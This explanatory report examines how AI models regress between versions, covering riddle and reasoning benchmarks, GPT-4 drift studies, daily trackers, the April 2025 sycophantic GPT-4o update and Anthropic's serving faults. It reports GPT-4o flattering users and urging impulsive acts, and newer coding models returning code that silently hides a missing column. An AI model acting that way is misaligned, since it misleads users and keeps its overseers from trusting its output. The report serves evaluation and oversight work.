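| GPT-4o to o1 | Malek and colleagues | 75.3 → 86.7 | 19.6 → 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | Malek and colleagues | 63.9 → 77.3 | 27.8 → 48.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro | Malek and colleagues | 79.4 → 93.8 | 17.5 → 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking | Malek and colleagues | 67 → 66 | 53 → 36 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 | Fascendini and colleagues | 89.3 → 86.0 | 46.1 → 43.3 |
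| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Fascendini and colleagues | 94.3 → 96.0 | 47.0 → 86.0 |

In four of the six comparisons, the newer model did much better on the altered questions, so the usual trend is improvement. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of a 30-riddle test. The averages also barely narrow down how many answers were lost, since they are compatible with a negative flip rate anywhere from about 3% to 46%.

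The clearest drop is for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a variant of Flash that reasons before it answers. It must have failed at least 11 of the 64 altered puzzles that Flash solved. Its score fell even more on the puzzles with a new setting, from 70% to 48%, so memorised wording is not the main reason. It also did worse at counting how often several words appear in a paragraph. With three words and a long paragraph, Flash succeeded at least once in five tries on 65% of the tasks, and Flash Thinking on 5%. Flash Thinking did better on some logic problems, though.

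Other studies confirm that altered puzzles are hard for models, but do not show that models lost an ability they once had. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on the best-known versions of 25 puzzles and on 149 variants. The top scores on the best-known versions were close to perfect, but the models did much worse on the variants. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

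A model may also ignore a change for reasons other than remembering the answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed clues from 53 puzzles about unfamiliar languages and found that three leading models sometimes gave answers the remaining text could not support. The models may have memorised the published answers or filled the gaps from what they knew about other languages, and the paper does not determine which.

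### Changing only the numbers

Researchers can also change a question without changing how to solve it. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem in which Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers tested four pairs of small numbers for *N* and *M*, at least 30 times each. GPT-4 almost always failed with one pair and almost always succeeded with another.

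Three control problems tested the skills this problem requires. They kept the first sentence and asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that nearly always failed the main problem did well on these, and the large differences in accuracy between pairs of numbers mostly disappeared. Trouble with reading the numbers, adding them or understanding family relationships therefore cannot explain the failures. The third control has the same answer as the main problem, *M* + 1, so the models could reach it when asked more directly.

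Average accuracy rose from 48.0% for GPT-4 to 58.9% for GPT-4o. But when results vary this much, a model could start failing completely on one pair of numbers while its average rises.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem, and it solved almost every version with the original wording. It still did badly on a closely related problem about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. The researchers suspect that the published problem had entered its training data. To test whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the published problem. Its accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did badly on the one about Alice and Bob. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment does not show that they do.

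Models trained to reason did better than conventional ones on newer variants of the problem, so these tests do not show that reasoning training makes models worse overall. But results varied widely between models with similar scores on standard tests. DeepSeek trained two Qwen models on reasoning examples. On a variant about friends, the one with seven billion weights scored 10.7% and the one with 32 billion scored 0.3%, although the larger model scored slightly higher on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Another reasoning model with 32 billion weights, s1.1, scored 69.8% on the friends variant.

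### Reasoning that overrides the question

The best evidence of lost answers comes from running the same questions with and without reasoning. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of famous puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model that reasoned at length treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the growing population from the original puzzle.

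The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models that, like Qwen3-8B, can run with reasoning on or off. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Altered puzzles, reasoning off → on | Altered AIME problems, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 → 37.2 | 43.4 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 → 38.0 | 42.7 → 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 → 52.8 | 50.7 → 46.7 |
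| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 → 65.6 | 52.2 → 46.1 |

Qwen3-32B's drop on the puzzles is so large that, with reasoning, it must have failed at least 45% of those it previously solved. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the same puzzles barely changed, so reasoning does not inevitably cause such a drop. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B, improved on the puzzles from 30.2% to 38.4%.

The models often understood the altered condition but failed to use it. Another language model read the start of each answer and judged that Qwen3-32B had understood the puzzle's conditions in 84% of attempts without reasoning and 96% with it. Among those attempts, accuracy fell from 74% without reasoning to 38% with it. This resembles the invented model that notices the detail more often but still follows the familiar pattern.

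Jang and colleagues then limited how many tokens Qwen3-32B could use for reasoning before it had to answer.

| Reasoning limit | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

There were only 34 altered AIME problems, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, but the two columns clearly move in opposite directions. A developer who allowed more reasoning would see a large gain on the standard competition and might not notice the loss on the altered problems.

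One remedy is to tell the model that the question contains no typing errors and that it must follow the conditions as written. The most effective of three such hints raised accuracy on the altered problems from 29.6% to 42.7% without lowering it on the originals. Jang and colleagues emphasise that the problem persisted. They acknowledge that a model is sometimes right to suspect an error in the question, since real users make typing errors.

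A new version may fail an easy question partly because it starts on the wrong approach, even if it could solve the question another way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from other models' examples and found that irrelevant wording was linked to which approach they took. Changing the first word of the reasoning, for instance to "Let" or "To", could greatly change its length and accuracy.

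### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can make a model less accurate even on very easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%.

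The models tried to use everything in the prompt. Newer Gemini versions made a related mistake when judging search results, giving too much weight to a single keyword. OpenAI's o3 was steadier in the fruit test, and when the prompt contained computer code, it did better if told to reason more.

In a second experiment, the researchers set no reasoning budget. They collected five answers to each question and ordered them by length. When the questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from about 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This does not prove that length caused the errors, because a model may write more after it has already gone wrong. R1 did not show the same decline when the researchers set the budget. The results for Opus 4 are stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because its accuracy fell in both experiments.

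Gema and colleagues also wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements to the questions tended to *raise* accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because the additions made the paradox harder to recognise.

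Longer reasoning can also replace a good rule of thumb with a worse one. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits without seeing any examples, it at first relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor. When it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples with real grades corrected this.

These experiments compared shorter and longer reasoning, not older and newer models. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests however long the models reasoned, so those tests would not reveal the losses.

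The Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier contest whose results appeared in 2023, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In Gema and colleagues' summary, the larger models used some of their extra capacity to imitate unwanted patterns or follow misleading signals. But longer reasoning did little harm to newer models' performance on those tasks, so size and reasoning length seem to cause different failures. The contest compared models of different sizes, which were not necessarily older and newer versions of the same model.

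Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models with more post-training still made mistakes on questions people find easy. Earlier models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave a plausible but wrong answer. The change makes errors harder to notice, but it is not a negative flip, because the earlier model had not answered correctly either.

### Counting letters and comparing decimals

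Some simple questions are hard for a language model because of how it receives text. The best-known example is counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". GPT-4o received the word as the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry", not as ten letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 7,790 words and found that it miscounted the letter *r* in 15.25% of them.

A model can avoid miscounting the letters in a word by writing them out first, which turns one hard step into several easy ones. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4o counted correctly after listing the letters. The reasoning model o1-preview counted correctly without such help, but took about 22 seconds. Skipping the reasoning could therefore bring the error back.

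Experiments disagree about how much of the problem comes from tokens. Three results suggest that they matter:

- Most models that Malek and colleagues tested could count how often a word appears in a paragraph but not how often a letter does. GPT-4o managed the letter task in at least one of five tries on only 15% of the paragraphs.
- Adding spelling information to a model's internal representation of each token raised letter counting by 14.8% in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). It did not help the model to spell words backwards.
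- In *See the Text* (2025), a small Qwen model counted letters correctly 63.8% of the time when it read the text as an image, up from 58.0% when it read tokens.

Many errors remained even in the last two experiments, and a better tokenizer alone would not correct a model that has learned to guess. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), splitting a word into single letters before the model read it gave similar or worse results. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models counted the items in a list more accurately when the items were random strings, which took about four times as many tokens. One Qwen model tended to give even numbers and answered "12" for 85% of lists with 11 items. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models usually gave the same count whatever the word was.

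An update can change the tokenizer, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that even small tokenizer changes within a model family alter how ordinary sentences are split. A new version might then miscount the letters in a word that the old version counted correctly, because it has learned less about how the new pieces are spelled. This is plausible, but the letter-counting experiments compare methods and models, and none shows a new version failing on words that an older version counted correctly.

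Malek and colleagues list a related problem, comparing the decimals 9.11 and 9.9, among known failures but do not test it. If a tokenizer splits the numbers at the decimal point, the model has to compare "11" with "9", and 11 is the larger whole number. The wrong answer would also be correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, and for dates, where 11 September comes after 9 September. Writing 9.9 as 9.90 removes the difficulty, but a model can take that kind of step only if it reasons before it answers.

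### Results from models released in 2026

Skipping reasoning can also hide or reverse progress in recent models. *Think Fast* (2026) tested several generations of models on puzzles without letting them write out their reasoning. On one set, GPT-5.4 solved 15%, no better than GPT-4's 19%, while GPT-5.5 solved 34%. On another, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15% but Opus 4.7 solved about 0%. If both Opus models received the same puzzles, Opus 4.7 failed nearly all the ones Opus 4.6 solved. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on three of the other sets and matched it on two. The drop does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.7 had lost the ability, because it may have answered in a format the test did not accept.

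Familiar associations can still mislead strong models. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested riddles from many cultures, including one that asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway. Several models answered with the railway itself. Letting GPT-5.5 search the web, a service change, lowered its accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, possibly because searching strengthened such associations. Reasoning, however, raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the riddles by 6.3 points.

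The newest models have made large gains on hard logic puzzles in their original form. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles they tried in each of several sets. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of 50 hard puzzles of one type. Because the older models had solved none, these results can't show a newer model failing a puzzle that an older one solved.

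On 50 very hard sudokus, many of the remaining failures were attempts that produced no answer. Opus 5.5 reached its limit of 100,000 output tokens on 14 puzzles, and technical errors ended 6 attempts by Astra and 11 by Sol, some after most of an hour. Running out of tokens before answering was therefore still a cause of failure in late 2026. The sudokus contained no misleading details, so they do not show whether an altered riddle would still fool the newest models. The most recent results for altered riddles come from models released in early 2026. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 still failed more than half of the riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about one in seven.

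## What outside observers of deployed models have found

Outsiders can also send ordinary requests to a deployed model before and after an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). OpenAI offered fixed versions, or *snapshots*, from March and June 2023, and the researchers gave the same questions to both snapshots of each model.

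The best-known test in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* was to decide whether a number is prime, with an instruction to think step by step. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. The revised paper reports a smaller drop, from 84.0% to 51.1%. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

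The first version and the revision report different results because they tested different numbers. The first version used 500 primes, so the right answer was always yes. The revision added 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, so the right answer was no half the time. In June, GPT-4 answered no to almost everything, which scores almost nothing on a test of only primes but about half marks on a balanced one.

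The revised figures for June work out to 12 correct answers on primes and 499 on composites. Twelve out of 500 is the original 2.4%, so the researchers probably reused their earlier data for the primes. If they did the same for March, the results were:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| **Primes identified, out of 500** | 488 | 12 |
| **Composites identified, out of 500** | about 352 | 499 |
| **Accuracy** | 84.0% | 51.1% |

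By this estimate, at least 476 primes were negative flips, which the older model got right and the newer one got wrong, and at least 147 composites were positive flips, which the older model got wrong and the newer one got right. The newer model failed about 57% of the cases the older one had answered correctly.

### Whether GPT-4 lost an ability

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) replied to the first version of the paper. It distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that the update had only changed the guess. In one answer, the March version listed all the primes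 it needed to divide 19,997 by, then called the number prime without doing any of the divisions.

The revised data seem to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because the March version identified about 70% of the composites. But they had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not, for example, spot a composite from its last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, and only about 5% have no factor below 30. A model that answered "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5, and "prime" for all others, would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as GPT-4 in March.

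The match does not prove that GPT-4 followed this rule. It sometimes tried other divisions, and in one answer it wrongly found a remainder when dividing 4,323 by 3. But a score that a last-digit check could produce is not evidence that GPT-4 could test harder numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the drop is weak evidence about mathematical ability. They were a little too harsh in describing the March version as guessing, though, because whatever it did worked for most numbers, and the June version no longer did it.

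The June version had mostly stopped writing out its steps. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 8.6 points instead of 33.

Another test in the revised paper is harder to explain as a changed guess. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is *happy* if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. With an instruction to work step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in the March version to 35.2% in the June version, and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%.

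The written steps therefore helped the March version answer correctly, and users who relied on them lost many correct answers. The June version may still have been able to do the calculation if a different prompt had made it write the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in a talk that October that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. Either way, results got worse for anyone who kept the old prompt.

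Outsiders could only speculate about why OpenAI's update had this effect. Kapoor told Scientific American that the later training data might have contained fewer primes and more composites. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested that training GPT-4 to avoid offensive answers might also have shortened its answers about prime numbers.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also used questions from the US medical licensing exam, where a model cannot score well by always giving the same answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell by much less, from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must therefore have been negative flips.

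### Correct code that stopped running

The same paper reports a large drop in GPT-4's programming scores that had little to do with programming skill. The researchers gave the model 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically, and submitted each response exactly as the model wrote it. In March, 26 of the 50 responses ran and passed the tests, compared with only 5 in June.

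The June version usually added formatting marks before and after its code. These marks make code look neat in a chat window, but they are not part of the programming language, so a program fails if they are left in. When the researchers removed the non-code text, the number of correct programs rose from 26 in March to 35 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised the first version of the paper for not checking whether the code was correct, and this later check supports their criticism. With only 50 problems, some of the improvement could be luck.

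A person could have copied the June code without the extra marks, but a company whose software ran the code directly would have seen at least 21 of the 26 working answers fail. Once it found the cause, the company could have fixed this with a short program that strips out the marks.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The change in its answers was even smaller but had a similar effect. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them, so software that looks for exactly "[yes]" would reject "[Yes]".

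Some losses appeared only when instructions were combined. GPT-4 was about as good in June as in March at adding a comma after each word, removing quotation marks or capitalising letters, with changes of no more than four percentage points. But when it had to remove quotation marks and add commas in the same text, its performance dropped by 24 points between March and June. In one combined task, it added a comma after every letter rather than every word.

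### An error that newer coding models hid

In January 2026, Jamie Twiss argued in a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that coding assistants increasingly write programs that run but give wrong results, with no error message to reveal the problem. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), which summarises the article, Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a program that used a column missing from its data table and asked them to fix it.

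No change to the code could supply the missing data, so the helpful response was to report that the column did not exist. Older versions tended to do this or add a check for the problem. Newer versions tended to return code that ran without revealing the problem. Suppose a shop's sales table has no column for discounts. Setting every discount to zero would remove the error message, but the shop would then overcharge every customer with a discount, without any warning.

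The summary describes the test as small, and its main example is a single broken program. Running that program many times can show how reliably a model handles it, but not how the model handles others. The example might still represent a wider problem, since McCoy and colleagues found that copies of BERT could fail an entire type of sentence. Testing that would take many different programs with missing data.

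If a user asks for finished code without commentary, a model that follows instructions closely has less opportunity to explain that the data are missing. Hiding the problem would still be a bad response, because the code could stop with a clear error message. But the newer model might do so because it follows instructions more closely than its predecessor, not because it is worse at finding the mistake. Comparing the versions with and without a request for an explanation would help separate these possibilities.

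Twiss also makes the broader claim that the quality of the main models levelled off in 2025 and then seemed to decline, but one impossible request is weak evidence for this. If anything, Yang and Wang's results on impossible mechanics problems suggest the opposite, because the one difference that held up on retesting favoured the newer version. Standard coding tests are little help in judging the narrower claim about hidden errors, because their tasks all have solutions, and a model could improve on every test while getting worse at recognising impossible tasks.

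### Instructions fitted to an older version

People who build products on a model usually adjust their instructions until the model does what they want, so the instructions end up suited to that particular version. Suppose a company's assistant often left out the refund policy, so the developers wrote "ALWAYS explain the refund policy". The old version then explained it about as often as they wanted. A new version that takes instructions more literally might explain the policy to a customer who only asked about opening hours. The developers would see a regression even though the new version followed their instructions better.

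Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how much a prompt's success can depend on the model version. They used a ready-made program from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The program required the model to write each step in a fixed format. The March version of GPT-4 often did not, so the program could not read its responses even when they contained the right answer. Only 1.2% of the final answers exactly matched the answer key in March, compared with 37.8% in June. GPT-3.5's score with the same program fell by almost nine percentage points over the same period.

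The clearest measurement from 2026 comes from Yu and colleagues' tests of models that judge search results. GPT-5 mini did much worse than GPT-4o mini with one set of instructions but slightly better with another. The tests show that instructions matter, but they don't isolate the effect of tailoring instructions to an older model, because they used ready-made instructions rather than ones a user had adjusted to suit GPT-4o mini.

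In September 2026, OpenAI reported that some instructions written for earlier models caused problems with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The instructions were *skills*, which are reusable sets of instructions that the company's coding assistant, Codex, can use for particular kinds of work. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Codex's product lead that some of these skills activated too often with Astra or led it not to check its own work. The report gives no figure for how often this happened.

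If a new model does worse with a company's old instructions, the company can try simpler ones before blaming the model. It should test these on both versions, because instructions rewritten for the new model could make the old one look worse than it was. McKeown told Scientific American that when a model changes, people suddenly have to write their prompts differently. This takes time even if the new model is better.

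### How outsiders check whether a service has changed

Models sample tokens at random, so some answers change even without an update. An observer can account for this by running the same version twice and using the disagreement between the two runs as a baseline.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 on 1,506 questions from opinion polls, and 27% of the model's answers changed. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%. Poll questions have no right answers, so these changes don't show that the model got worse.

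The researchers knew which version they were using because OpenAI labelled the snapshots. Without a label, the same change in answers could come from new weights or from any of several changes to the service. An observer can rule out some of these by using the developer's API with a fixed system prompt and fixed reasoning effort. If the change remains, the chat application's system prompt doesn't fully explain it, but new weights or new serving software still could.

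Measurements other than the share of tasks solved can help narrow down the cause of a decline. Marginlab, a website that tracks coding assistants, tests Anthropic's Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of real programming problems. It also records cost, running time, token use and how often the assistant uses software tools. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* suggests that a longer running time without more tokens may point to slow servers. More tool use with fewer solved tasks may mean that the model is trying more approaches without success. These clues are useful, but retraining and a service change can produce the same pattern.

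Small changes are hard to detect with so few tasks. The tracker counts a change as statistically significant at about 13.8 percentage points over one day (50 results), 4.8 points over a week (350 results) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 results). If one task in 50 needs a rare skill and an update makes the model fail all such tasks, the average would fall by at most two points, so the tracker could miss the loss even after four weeks. An observer who kept separate results for each task would have a better chance of noticing it. If a task succeeded 30 days in a row and then failed five days in a row, the failures would be unlikely to be due to chance.

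Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, a model that never changed would appear to have changed on about five days out of 95. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, followed both assistants' daily results on SWE-Bench-Pro before GPT-6 Astra came out. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, the typical share of tasks solved rose from about 54% to 65%. It stayed there for about a month, then fell over the last week to 52% on the final day.

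Brown thinks the decline is real and suggests several possible causes, including routing and heavy use of the service. But Brown gives only the final day's figure, which is much weaker evidence than a whole week of low results would be. If that figure came from 50 tasks, as Marginlab's daily figures do, a drop of 13 points would fall just short of Marginlab's threshold. Brown also runs a paid service that lets customers switch between models, and so has a commercial interest in showing that models change.

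The results for Codex changed little across three versions, at about 58% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 54% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for GPT-5.5. Brown takes this as evidence that the newer versions were no better. But the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could have come with any negative flip rate from zero to 44%.

### Complaints after a launch

Users often complain that a model has got worse, and some of these complaints probably reflect changing expectations. During the dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. People who had learned to get good results from the old version also notice new failures more readily than new successes on tasks they had given up on.

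A measured decline can confirm that something changed. For example, qwesr123 pointed out on a programmers' forum, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, that Marginlab had recorded a drop of about 4% over a month in early 2026.

Users criticised GPT-6 Astra soon after its launch in September 2026, but early tests mostly showed progress or little change. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same programming tasks in Codex. The share of tasks with working code rose from 67.6% with Sol to 82.1% with Astra, and the share that passed the security tests rose from 20.1% to 34.1%. If each model tried every task once, at most 17.9% of the tasks could have worked with Sol but failed with Astra.

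Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* shows a smaller difference. It measures how well models extend a program over many stages, with 196 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28 checkpoints by the strict measure, and Astra passed 32. Astra did slightly worse by two other measures, with 62 passes to Sol's 63 and 136 to Sol's 139. These differences are too small to show that either model was better, and the two models also ran in different versions of Codex.

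Neither comparison repeated its test daily, so neither could show whether the service was getting worse while users were complaining. OpenAI's statement, as reported by Sina, shows that some complaints had a real basis. Besides the problem with old skills, the company found that an optional experiment in how Codex managed long conversations could make Astra stop too early or reply to old messages. It estimated that this had affected 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some systems running the model also had incorrect settings, and OpenAI measured lower quality in the requests they handled.

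The conversation experiment and the incorrect settings were changes to the service, which would explain how the model could do well in a test but badly for some customers. If 5% of requests go to faulty systems that lower the success rate from 90% to 60%, overall success falls by only 1.5 percentage points. That is too little for Marginlab's tracker to detect reliably with 1,400 results, but a user whose requests all went to those systems would see four times as many failures.

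OpenAI said it had fixed these problems by 12 September. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the complaints the faults caused without repeated measurements from before and after the repairs. Some users may also have disliked habits that Astra learned in training, and changes to the service would not necessarily remove those.

A later update, GPT-6.2 Astra, raised similar doubts. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback on the model was negative, although it did well on difficult benchmarks. Mowshowitz himself criticized it for often misjudging what the user wanted, even though it could solve extremely hard problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company still had work to do to make its new models pleasant to use.

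micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) offers some measurements of what had changed. The author runs a system in which two coding models attempt the same real task, and compares how many tokens each one uses. Relative to their opponents, GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol reasoned much less than earlier versions had. Comparing models on the same task makes it less likely that the drop came from users sending easier work.

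One outside observer infers that OpenAI tuned the models to save money, while Altman presented their low token use as an advantage. The token counts are consistent with both accounts. A model may use fewer tokens because it reasons more efficiently, or because it stops before it has correctly interpreted the request. To tell these apart, an observer would need to give GPT-6.2 Astra more reasoning effort on tasks that it fails but its predecessor solved, and check whether it then solves them.

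## What developers' release tests have caught and missed

Developers can check explanations that outsiders can only guess at, because they know what they changed and can change it back. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of updates that made their products worse, including which tests they ran beforehand and why those tests didn't stop the release. In most of these cases, users complained before the developer had found the cause.

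### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update changed the model's post-training. OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model. This time the adjustments included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

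Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. In an invented example, the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change makes ratings 20% of the total reward, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change has the same effect as raising that share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested either change alone would see training still favour the candid answer.

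OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the finished model's behaviour before it launched:

- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an *A/B test*, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
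- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less positive. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. The test results were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI decided to launch the model because users had responded well.

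The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured the same kind of user approval that had helped to train the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the test. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If the new prompt worked as well as OpenAI says, the update probably changed the model's default behaviour more than its ability to be candid, as with GPT-5's loss of restraint.

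In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's conversations with ChatGPT develop over time. Its fuller account of 2 May added the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway. Neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic either version was, so the size of the regression is unknown.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update, but they might miss a different fault that users liked.

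### Faults in the machines that run the model

A model can also get worse without any retraining, and tests of the model itself may miss the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults of this kind from August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens, where they got worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

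Errors in even a small share of requests can affect many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the errors were not independent. Some users had long runs of bad answers while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

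The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. A reply to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third was harder to find because an earlier repair had hidden it. The servers split the list of token probabilities across several chips, then looked for the most probable tokens. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the servers sometimes dropped the most probable one. Suppose a model gives "blue" a 90% chance of being the next word in an answer about the blue whale. If "blue" is dropped, the model has to choose among words that together had only a 10% chance.

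Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests a server was processing together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

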